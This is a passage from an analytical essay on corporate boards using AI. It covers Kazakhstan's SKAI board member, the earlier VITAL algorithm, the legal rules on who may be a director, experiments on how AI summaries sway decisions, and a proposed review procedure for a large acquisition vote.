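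Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions Are Here, but Negotiable* (2026) advises companies to negotiate the wording of AI exclusions in their insurance policies. Those exclusions may be hard to find. Fenwick warns that coverage may be shrinking through revised definitions and small carve-outs rather than one conspicuous clause.

Irvin and colleagues also propose changing the indemnity so that it treats directors as acting in good faith when they rely on information from the company's officers, even if AI created some of it. Like the reliance defense, this change would help Marsh only if his AI summary came from the company secretary. They suggest telling the public that the board uses AI, because otherwise an insurer might argue that a director who took the fee and left the work to a machine had committed fraud. D&O policies exclude deliberate fraud.

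### The seat at Samruk-Kazyna

At Harrow, people still cast every vote. Kazakhstan's government went further on 26 September 2025, when it elected an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the board of its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna. The fund controls many of the country's largest companies, including its railway. An aide to the president had left the board the day before.

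Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), published on 2 October, introduced SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights. The system uses a Kazakh language model and the board's decisions since 2008. It runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. A person with such close ties to the fund would struggle to qualify as an independent director.

The prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, chaired SKAI's first meeting, which the government describes in *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen 75 percent over nine months, to 721 billion tenge, and forecast that they would far exceed the year's plan. The fund's chief executive told Birchall that SKAI "voted on all the items". Management normally presents favorable purchasing results, and an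 independent director would ask how management had calculated them.

According to the government's account, the fund signed 7,227 contracts with 497 producers, compared with 414 contracts with 516 producers a year earlier. The earlier figures look wrong, since they come to less than one contract per producer. The mistake may be SKAI's or a press officer's. A colleague could have asked a human director to explain those numbers, but with SKAI the question would have to go to whoever loaded its data, and the published accounts don't identify that person.

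They also do not reveal SKAI's instructions. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana News that people will write SKAI's prompts and that outsiders will never learn the wording. Another director who influences those prompts may in effect have two votes.

SKAI's status has since become more modest. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of its sustainability reporting for 2025, lists four independent directors, all of them human, and lists SKAI only as a member. HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a 2026 draft listing document for the fund's railway company, describes SKAI as an "additional member on a pilot basis". But *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), a notice from Kazakhstan's stock exchange (KASE), counts SKAI among the board's "eight people".

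*Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that Nurlan Zhakupov, the chief executive who called SKAI's appointment a "quantum leap", was replaced on 1 December. A pilot often depends on its sponsor, so SKAI's seat may now be less secure.

### Could someone overturn a decision it voted on?

Kazakhstan's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law, according to Birchall. The likely reason is that the law on joint-stock companies, which Ospanov (2025) quotes in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, allows only a natural person, meaning a human being, to be a board member. The fund replied to an association of minority shareholders by citing its own special law, under which its sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov points out that this does not settle who is eligible to be a director.

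Kazakh law lets shareholders challenge a board decision that broke the rules on procedure if the decision harmed them or the company. Board members can also challenge such a decision if they missed the meeting or voted against it. The only shareholder here is the government, which chose SKAI and is unlikely to complain, so the most likely challenger is a director who lost a vote.

Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* shows that 16 of the board's 21 meetings in 2025 were absentee votes, in which members return ballots without meeting. SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after its election. Only five meetings all year were in person, so at least one of SKAI's six was an absentee vote. Someone presumably had to complete or submit its ballot, but Kazakh law forbids directors to delegate their work. A court could see that person as a clerk or as an unelected director.

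The board decides by simple majority, so one can work out when SKAI's vote would count (leaving aside any casting vote for the chair):

- When SKAI joined, there were six human members. If they split three to three, SKAI could pass the decision, and striking out its vote would undo it.
- Since April 2026 there have been seven. If they split four to three in favor and SKAI sides with the three, the result is a tie, so SKAI can block what most of the people want. It can't push through something that most of them oppose.
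- If the people all agree, SKAI's vote changes nothing, and a court might leave the decision alone.
- If half of the eight members must take part for a vote to be valid, ballots from three people and SKAI would be enough. Without SKAI, they would fall one short.

The board sets the terms of large bond issues and approves the purchase or sale of stakes of 10 percent or more, so investors who had no say in a decision could be hurt if a court annulled it because SKAI took part. Ospanov advises them to get a written promise of compensation in case that happens. None of the accounts published so far mentions a lawsuit on these grounds.

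Kazakhstan's law on AI took effect in January 2026. Khamidullina writes that the law doesn't define the developer, distributor or integrator of an AI system, which makes it hard to assign fault among them.

SKAI's board vote may also be a smaller issue than the influence of AI assistants on other decisions. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* sets a target of taking up to 70 percent of decisions with AI support within two years, as the fund extends its AI assistants to its portfolio companies. An assistant's influence on a manager's recommendation would be much harder to find than a board vote, which is at least visible enough to challenge.

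### An earlier "director" in Hong Kong

SKAI had a well-known predecessor called VITAL, an algorithm that Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, said had joined its board in May 2014. *Talk About Board Diversity! An Artificial Intelligence Director!* (2014) quotes the press release, which called VITAL an "equal member". Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* described it as the sixth member, with a vote on whether to invest in a company. The firm's Charles Groome said the goal was to draw attention to developing VITAL as an independent decision maker.

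Later accounts are more skeptical of VITAL's role. Duke University's *When Machines Call the Shots* (2023) says only that VITAL "purportedly" had a vote. Shekshnia and Yakubovich, in an article that Board Agenda republished, write that it had full voting power but was "really just a faster data analyst".

Dmitry Kaminskiy, the firm's managing partner, told the Nikkei Asian Review in 2017 that the firm treated VITAL as a board member with observer status and that the board had agreed not to invest in anything VITAL didn't support. VITAL had less formal power than a director, but this agreement may have given it more in practice, because it could block any deal, and one vote in six rarely decides the outcome. The human directors had made the rule, though, and could drop it at any time.

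Kaminskiy believed that the fund would have failed without VITAL because it would have invested in "overhyped projects", according to Carol Musyoka's 2018 blog post *Artificial Intelligence In The Boardroom*. The only support for this is his own word, and nobody can check which of the rejected companies would have succeeded.

### Why directors have to be people

Company laws differ on whether one company can be a director of another, but none of these leaves room for an AI system:

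| Place | Who can be a director |
|---|---|
| Delaware | Natural persons only |
| Australia | Individuals aged 18 or over |
| Germany (stock corporations) | Natural persons with full legal capacity |
| Kazakhstan | Natural persons only |
| Britain | People or companies, but at least one must be a natural person |
| Hong Kong | Natural persons only at public companies; most private companies may also have a company as a director, but need at least one natural person |
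| France (public limited companies) | People or companies, but a company must name a person to represent it |

The reason is fairly plain from the French rule, under which the person the company names is as liable as a director would be. A court can question human directors under oath, fine them or ban them from running companies. It could order Samruk-Kazyna to delete SKAI, but the penalty would fall mainly on the fund.

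These rules control who holds the title of director but do much less about who influences the board. English law partly addresses influence through the concept of a shadow director, which Oxford Law Blogs describes as a person whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow. Shadow directors owe many of the same duties as formally appointed ones. An AI system can't be a shadow director because it isn't a person. But a founder who wrote the instructions for the board's AI tool might be one if the directors habitually did what the tool recommended. A vendor that only sold access to the model probably wouldn't be.

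### Is the gap real?

Those who think so argue first that AI advice is hard to inspect. Lawyers can question bankers under oath about their advice, but Irvin and colleagues warn that neither a company's managers nor a model's own engineers may understand how the model works, which makes errors hard to correct. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors at the search firm Odgers, asked Birchall how anyone can test whether an algorithm's answer is right.

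The opposing view is that existing law already settles who is accountable. As Joanne McEnteggart told Birchall, a bot can't be personally responsible in law, so responsibility stays with the human directors whatever they consulted. The Air Canada ruling applied much the same logic to a company.

This second view is right about who is responsible but less convincing about the consequences. At Harrow, the charter may protect the directors, the contract caps the vendor's liability, and the insurer may refuse to pay. Most of this was true before AI, but at least where an AI tool replaces a bank or consulting firm, Harrow also loses an adviser it could have sued for a large sum.

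Whether directors can do what the second view asks depends on what they have to check. None of them could explain how a large model reached its answer, but no court has required that so far. They can check the answer itself, but this is slow. Suppose the pack for the Binh deal contains 400 factual claims that came through an AI tool, and each takes five minutes to verify. One director would need about 33 hours. Eight directors sharing the work would need about four hours each, which is reasonable for a large acquisition but not for every paper management sends.

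A forecast is harder to check because directors can examine its assumptions but have no document that proves it right. They can always refuse to rely on advice they can't assess, so any director can meet a duty to do so. That duty would become unfair if courts also expected boards to use AI, or if AI produced so much of the board pack that refusing to rely on it left directors without the information they need.

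Directors have the least control over AI output that never reaches them. If the model that ranked thirty targets for Harrow's deal team wrongly placed a better company 19th, the loss could be larger than anything at stake in the Binh contract. The employee who ran the ranking could have prevented the loss, but no one will ask them to explain it because no one will know it happened.

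## Which safeguards work against which failures?

A board could require management to list in its papers any AI steps that directors would otherwise never hear about, such as the ranking of targets. This would be easy and sensible, but nobody seems to have tested it or most other safeguards for AI advice. Researchers have tested a few in experiments, such as forming a view before seeing the AI's, but not with real boards. The rest are supported only by legal reasoning or by advice from law firms and directors' institutes.

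| Failure | Safeguard | How it works | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Check important claims against source documents | Someone opens the page behind each claim | Strong where a document can settle the matter |
| Omissions | Read the papers, then ask specific questions of the full files | The search starts from what the board needs to know, not from the summary | Weak |
| Too little checking | Write down a view before seeing the AI's | The AI's answer is no longer the starting point | Several experiments; seems to need enough time |
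| Flattery and overconfidence | Ask for the case against, and for neutral evidence | The user sees what a one-sided answer leaves out | Mixed experiments |
| Shared mistakes | Use models from different vendors | Some of their errors differ | Small gains in one experiment with simple models |
| Hidden slant | Vendor disclosure and testing | Swapping names between two offers exposes a preference for a name | Good for simple slants, poor for hidden loyalties |
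| Unmarked AI text | Mark it in board papers | Readers know what to check | Weak; one study, apparently of simulated boards |
| Leaks | Written policies and approved tools | Contracts limit what a vendor may keep | Legal reasoning and advice |
| A chief executive who confides in a chatbot instead of the board | Ask for unsolved problems early | Admitting doubt becomes routine | Theory only |
| Unclear responsibility | Keep key prompts and outputs; reserve decisions for people | A named person can explain each step | Law and advice |

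### Checking facts and finding omissions

Checking a claim against its source is the most dependable safeguard, but few directors have time to check all 400 AI-derived claims in Harrow's board pack. Suppose eight of them are wrong. A random check of 40 claims would take more than three hours and have only a 57 percent chance of finding any of the eight. It makes more sense to check the claims that could change the vote, such as how much of Binh's output goes to its largest customer. Checking ten of those would take less than an hour.

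To find an omission, a director has to start with a question. She could ask the tool to list, with page numbers, every contract that Binh's sale could end, and then open those pages. This works only if the contracts are among the files the tool could read, so the board also needs a list of those files. Software that checks summaries for omissions is not yet good enough to replace this work.

Asking the AI to explain itself doesn't seem to help much. In an experiment in *From Text to Trust* (2025), people received advice from an AI model while predicting strangers' incomes and whether defendants would reoffend. Adding an AI-written analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or how often they followed wrong advice.

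A March 2026 guide from New Zealand's Institute of Directors tells management to label AI-assisted content, cite sources and disclose assumptions. The sources are probably more useful than the label. The guide's own cover, for example, is labelled "AI assisted", and a credit inside attributes the cover picture to Copilot, but a reader can't tell whether AI also helped write the advice.

### Forming a view first

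Reading the source material first can reduce an AI summary's influence. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to judge four products, including a camera and a dog leash, that a friend wanted them to buy. Everyone saw the product page first. Half then read an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four real reviews, and half read them in the opposite order. The summary moved opinions by an estimated 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews and 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

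Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary, even though the summary sometimes influenced them more. Directors who say they only glance at the AI summary may therefore underestimate its effect on them. The effect on a board could be larger than in the experiment, because participants had only four reviews to read, while a director who starts with the summary may never finish a 300-page pack.

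Numbers can have a similar effect. In a preregistered study in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people saw a misleading figure either before or after the background information and then made an estimate. Suppose an AI forecasts first-year sales of $50 million for Binh, and actual sales turn out to be $30 million. At the study's average rates, people who saw the forecast first would guess about $40 million, and those who saw it last about $36 million. Reading the background first would therefore reduce the error but not remove it. The exact difference is uncertain because the paper reports a smaller effect size than its averages imply.

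Directors also need enough time to form a view. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of conflicting documents about a civic decision and asked them to write a reasoned recommendation. Some had a chatbot from the start, some only in the last third of the session, and some not at all. With 30 minutes, people who began on their own wrote better essays and remembered the documents better. But with 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays.

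A director who gets 900 pages on a Friday for a Monday meeting is more like the people who had 10 minutes. A rule that directors must form their own view first could therefore make their preparation worse unless the board also gets shorter papers or more time.

Writing down a view first is not enough by itself. The managers in the Nvidia experiment recorded their forecasts before using ChatGPT, and it still made their forecasts worse. But nobody would have known this without the first forecasts, and a board that keeps directors' first views can likewise find out whether its AI tool is helping.

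### Asking for the case against

An AI devil's advocate can improve group decisions under some conditions, and newer studies have examined how it affects the group's members. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" and gave them tasks such as choosing whom to promote. When an AI regularly questioned the group's emerging view, the atmosphere improved and people were more satisfied.

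Another version let the junior send objections privately to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The study examined how people experienced the discussion, so it doesn't show whether either version led to better choices. In an earlier study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior felt less isolated when the AI also disagreed, but another doubted it was worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same.

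A chair could reasonably have an AI raise general objections with the whole board. But using the AI to disguise one non-executive's doubts seems like a bad idea, particularly on a board of eight, where the other members could probably guess whose doubts they were.

Two chairs interviewed by INSEAD Knowledge consulted AI after their boards had reached conclusions. In the Netherlands, Claude agreed with three of the board's four conclusions, and the board then debated the fourth in more depth. In Finland, ChatGPT reviewed the results of a two-day strategy retreat and made the same recommendations as the board, which became more confident. The Dutch board benefited more because the disagreement led it to re-examine one of its conclusions. If a model has already seen the board's answer, its agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

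Neutral evidence may help more than objections, as it did in the number game.

### Using more than one model

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people used advice from one, three or five AI models, each of which was right 70 percent of the time. With three advisers instead of one, people's accuracy in predicting incomes rose from 70.6 to 73.7 percent. They also got better at predicting whether someone would want a second date, but not significantly better at predicting reoffending. Adding two more advisers did not improve accuracy further.

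Agreement among the models made people give up correct answers. In the income task, people who were right at first kept their answer only 21 percent of the time when all three models were wrong, compared with 60 percent when one model disagreed with the wrong majority. But disagreement also made people less likely to accept good advice. People who were wrong at first switched 46 percent of the time when two models were right, compared with 90 percent when all three were.

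These advisers were simple statistical models with explanations written by GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't show how much a board gains from buying tools from two vendors. Harrow should treat a disagreement between two tools as a reason to read the documents, but it should not skip reading them just because the tools agree, since models often make the same mistakes.

### Testing for slant

Asking for a neutral comparison table can remove a simple slant, and swapping vendors' names can reveal one. Companies should repeat such tests after each model update, since earlier results may no longer apply. Someone outside the deal team should run the tests and read the tool's instructions.

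Vendor contracts offer limited protection against biased advice. Goodwin recommends audit rights, notice of security breaches, limits on training and a fixed deletion schedule. These terms protect the company's data but don't oblige a vendor to disclose who pays it or what it has told the model to favor. A board would have to ask for that disclosure separately. No experiment shows that such disclosure makes directors more careful, and even an honest vendor may not know about a preference that its model learned in training.

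### Approved tools and reserved decisions

The court order that made OpenAI preserve deleted chats is the best evidence that contract terms matter. According to Goodwin, the order did not cover customers with enterprise agreements or with "zero data retention", under which the vendor does not store prompts or answers.

Telstra, the Australian telecoms company, built a dedicated AI agent for its board and required directors to finish training before using it. Its company secretary told the Australian Institute of Company Directors that the directors had not used AI in their Telstra work before then. Even with a company's own tool, an employee's search might turn up the board's papers if there are no internal barriers.

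Law firms broadly agree on what a company's AI policy should say. Skadden's *Do's and Don'ts of Using AI* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) advises keeping confidential material out of unvetted tools. Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) also recommends including sample prompts that make answers easier to verify. Few companies tell directors to check AI output at all, so this would fill a gap. But this is legal advice, and neither firm offers evidence that companies with such policies have fewer leaks or make better decisions.

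Many boards are also deciding which decisions to reserve for people. Joanne McEnteggart told Birchall that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which comes close to giving it the deciding vote even though only people formally vote. Under California's privacy rules for automated decisions, as Akin describes them, a human reviewer counts as involved only if that person can interpret the output, analyzes it alongside other information and has the authority to overrule it. The rules don't apply to board votes, but reserving a decision for people achieves very little if the directors don't meet this test.

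### Do boards with enforced policies perform better?

OnBoard claims that boards with an enforced AI policy rate themselves 32 points more effective than boards with no policy. The underlying figures, 88 and 55 percent, differ by 33 points, and the one-point discrepancy is presumably due to rounding.

The survey asked whether the board's success had improved or declined over the past 12 months, and these percentages are the share of respondents who chose the two most favorable answers. They therefore measure reported change, not how effective a board is. They would include a weak board that got slightly better but not an excellent board that stayed the same. Only a fifth of the respondents were directors, and a quarter were board administrators, some of whom may have helped write the policy.

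About 32 of the 531 respondents had an enforced policy. That is a small group, but the gap is still too large to put down to chance. The harder problem is deciding what caused it:

| Stage of policy | Share reporting better effectiveness |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Being drafted | 70% |
| Basic guidelines | 81% |
| Formal and shared | 79% |
| Enforced | 88% |

Boards still drafting a policy were already 15 points ahead of those with none, so nearly half the gap appears before directors have any finished rules to follow. OnBoard says the biggest step is the 11 points from drafting to basic guidelines, although its table shows that the 15-point step from no policy to drafting is larger. It also says that ratings climb at every stage, but they fall slightly between basic guidelines and a formal policy.

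A new, energetic chair could explain much of this, since they might both improve the board and get a policy written. Money could also explain it, and OnBoard acknowledges that boards with enforced policies are more likely to be large and corporate. OnBoard argues that if sophistication were the cause, the ratings would jump only at the top, but sophistication comes in degrees and could produce the same gradual rise.

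People are also poor judges of how AI affects their work. In the experiment by Zhi and colleagues, participants rated their own critical thinking almost the same across conditions, even though the conditions clearly affected their essays. A better test would be to take a corporate group with dozens of subsidiary boards, introduce the policy at a random half of them, plant a few harmless errors in every board's papers and count how many each board catches.

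### Advice from two directors' institutes

The Australian institute's guide dates from January 2026, before the Star judgment, and the New Zealand one from March. Both tell directors to read the full board papers, keep confidential material out of public tools and have a person review AI-drafted minutes. They differ more on what happens around the meeting.

New Zealand's institute wants directors to disclose at the start of each meeting how they used AI to prepare. The AICD asks boards to discuss AI use openly and agree on rules. Disclosure at every meeting would tell colleagues more, but it may be hard to get. Nicholas Davis, a professor who discusses the subject with leaders, told the AICD that people who admit using AI often regret it when others at the table become judgmental.

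The New Zealand checklist also includes AI-generated question lists that the chair has approved. The AICD warns that limiting directors to agreed prompts could narrow the discussion. Its concern seems justified, since boards often need to ask a question that isn't on the list. An approved list would do less harm as a minimum that directors can add to.

The AICD is more cautious about using AI live in meetings. It advises boards to let directors speak before anyone prompts the AI, and to avoid tools whose answers nobody can verify during the meeting. The New Zealand guide suggests that AI can help directors evaluate management's answers in the meeting, but doesn't say that directors should speak first. Neither institute offers experiments to support its rules, though the research on order supports the AICD's rule that directors speak first.

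### Where the safeguards conflict

Good records let a board trace a bad recommendation, but they also give opponents in a lawsuit more material to examine. Goodwin advises boards to treat the approved minutes as the only official record, and New Zealand's institute wants transcripts deleted once the minutes are finished. If directors delete the records of their prompts and initial views that quickly, nobody can find out a year later whether the AI misled them.

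Whether good records help or hurt directors legally depends on what the directors did. Thin minutes helped Star's non-executives, but a director who carefully checked a contract would want the record to show it. For large decisions, a reasonable compromise is to keep a short note of the tools used, the main questions, the claims checked and each director's first view, and to routinely delete everything else. Lawyers should approve the arrangement beforehand, because the note could become evidence.

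A single approved tool is easier to secure, but it exposes every director to the same mistakes. Approving two tools from different vendors would reduce this risk somewhat, but would require another contract and security review. Letting directors choose their own tools would give the most variety, but with the weakest security.

Access to documents involves a similar choice. The AICD recommends limiting a board's tool mainly to board papers and governance records, which keeps directors out of daily operations. But then the tool can't find a contract that management left out of those papers. For a large acquisition, a board could give its tool access to the deal files for a few weeks and remove it after the vote.

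Labels may also become less useful as AI spreads. If every paper carries one, it no longer helps a busy director decide what to check.

### A procedure for one large decision

Suppose Harrow's eight non-executives will vote on Binh in two weeks. The times below are estimates and exclude reading the board pack, which directors have to do anyway.

1. Management lists where it, its lawyers and its consultants used AI, which files the tools could read, and who answers for each part of the paper. It also lists the problems it hasn't solved. This takes staff three hours.
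2. Each director reads the papers without an AI summary and writes down a likely vote, a sales forecast, the biggest worry and what would change their mind. This takes 20 minutes each, plus an hour for the company secretary to collect the answers.
3. Directors then use an approved tool to look for what they missed, and open the pages it cites. Allow 45 minutes each.
4. Someone outside the deal team asks two models from different vendors for a neutral comparison of the options, the results of similar acquisitions and the case against buying Binh. The directors see the answers only after they have submitted their own views. This takes three hours of staff time.
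5. Two directors check the ten claims that matter most against the original documents, with help from Harrow's lawyers. Allow two hours each.
6. At the meeting, the chair shows the range of first views without names. Directors speak before anyone presents the AI's case against, and the chair speaks last. Management answers questions and then leaves the room. This adds an hour to the meeting.
7. The directors vote, and each gives a reason that doesn't depend on "the AI recommended it". This takes ten minutes, and the secretary needs an hour to write the note for the file.
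8. A year later, the board spends 30 minutes comparing the first views and the AI's answers with what happened.

Altogether this takes 26 hours of directors' time and eight hours of staff time. Most directors would spend two and three-quarter hours on it, and the two who check the claims would each spend two hours more. That is little time to spend on a purchase that could lose $40 million, but too much for a routine lease.

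If a rival bid forces a vote the next morning, directors may do better to use AI from the start, as the people with only 10 minutes did in the experiment. They should still check the ten most important claims and ask whether the seller would refuse two more days.
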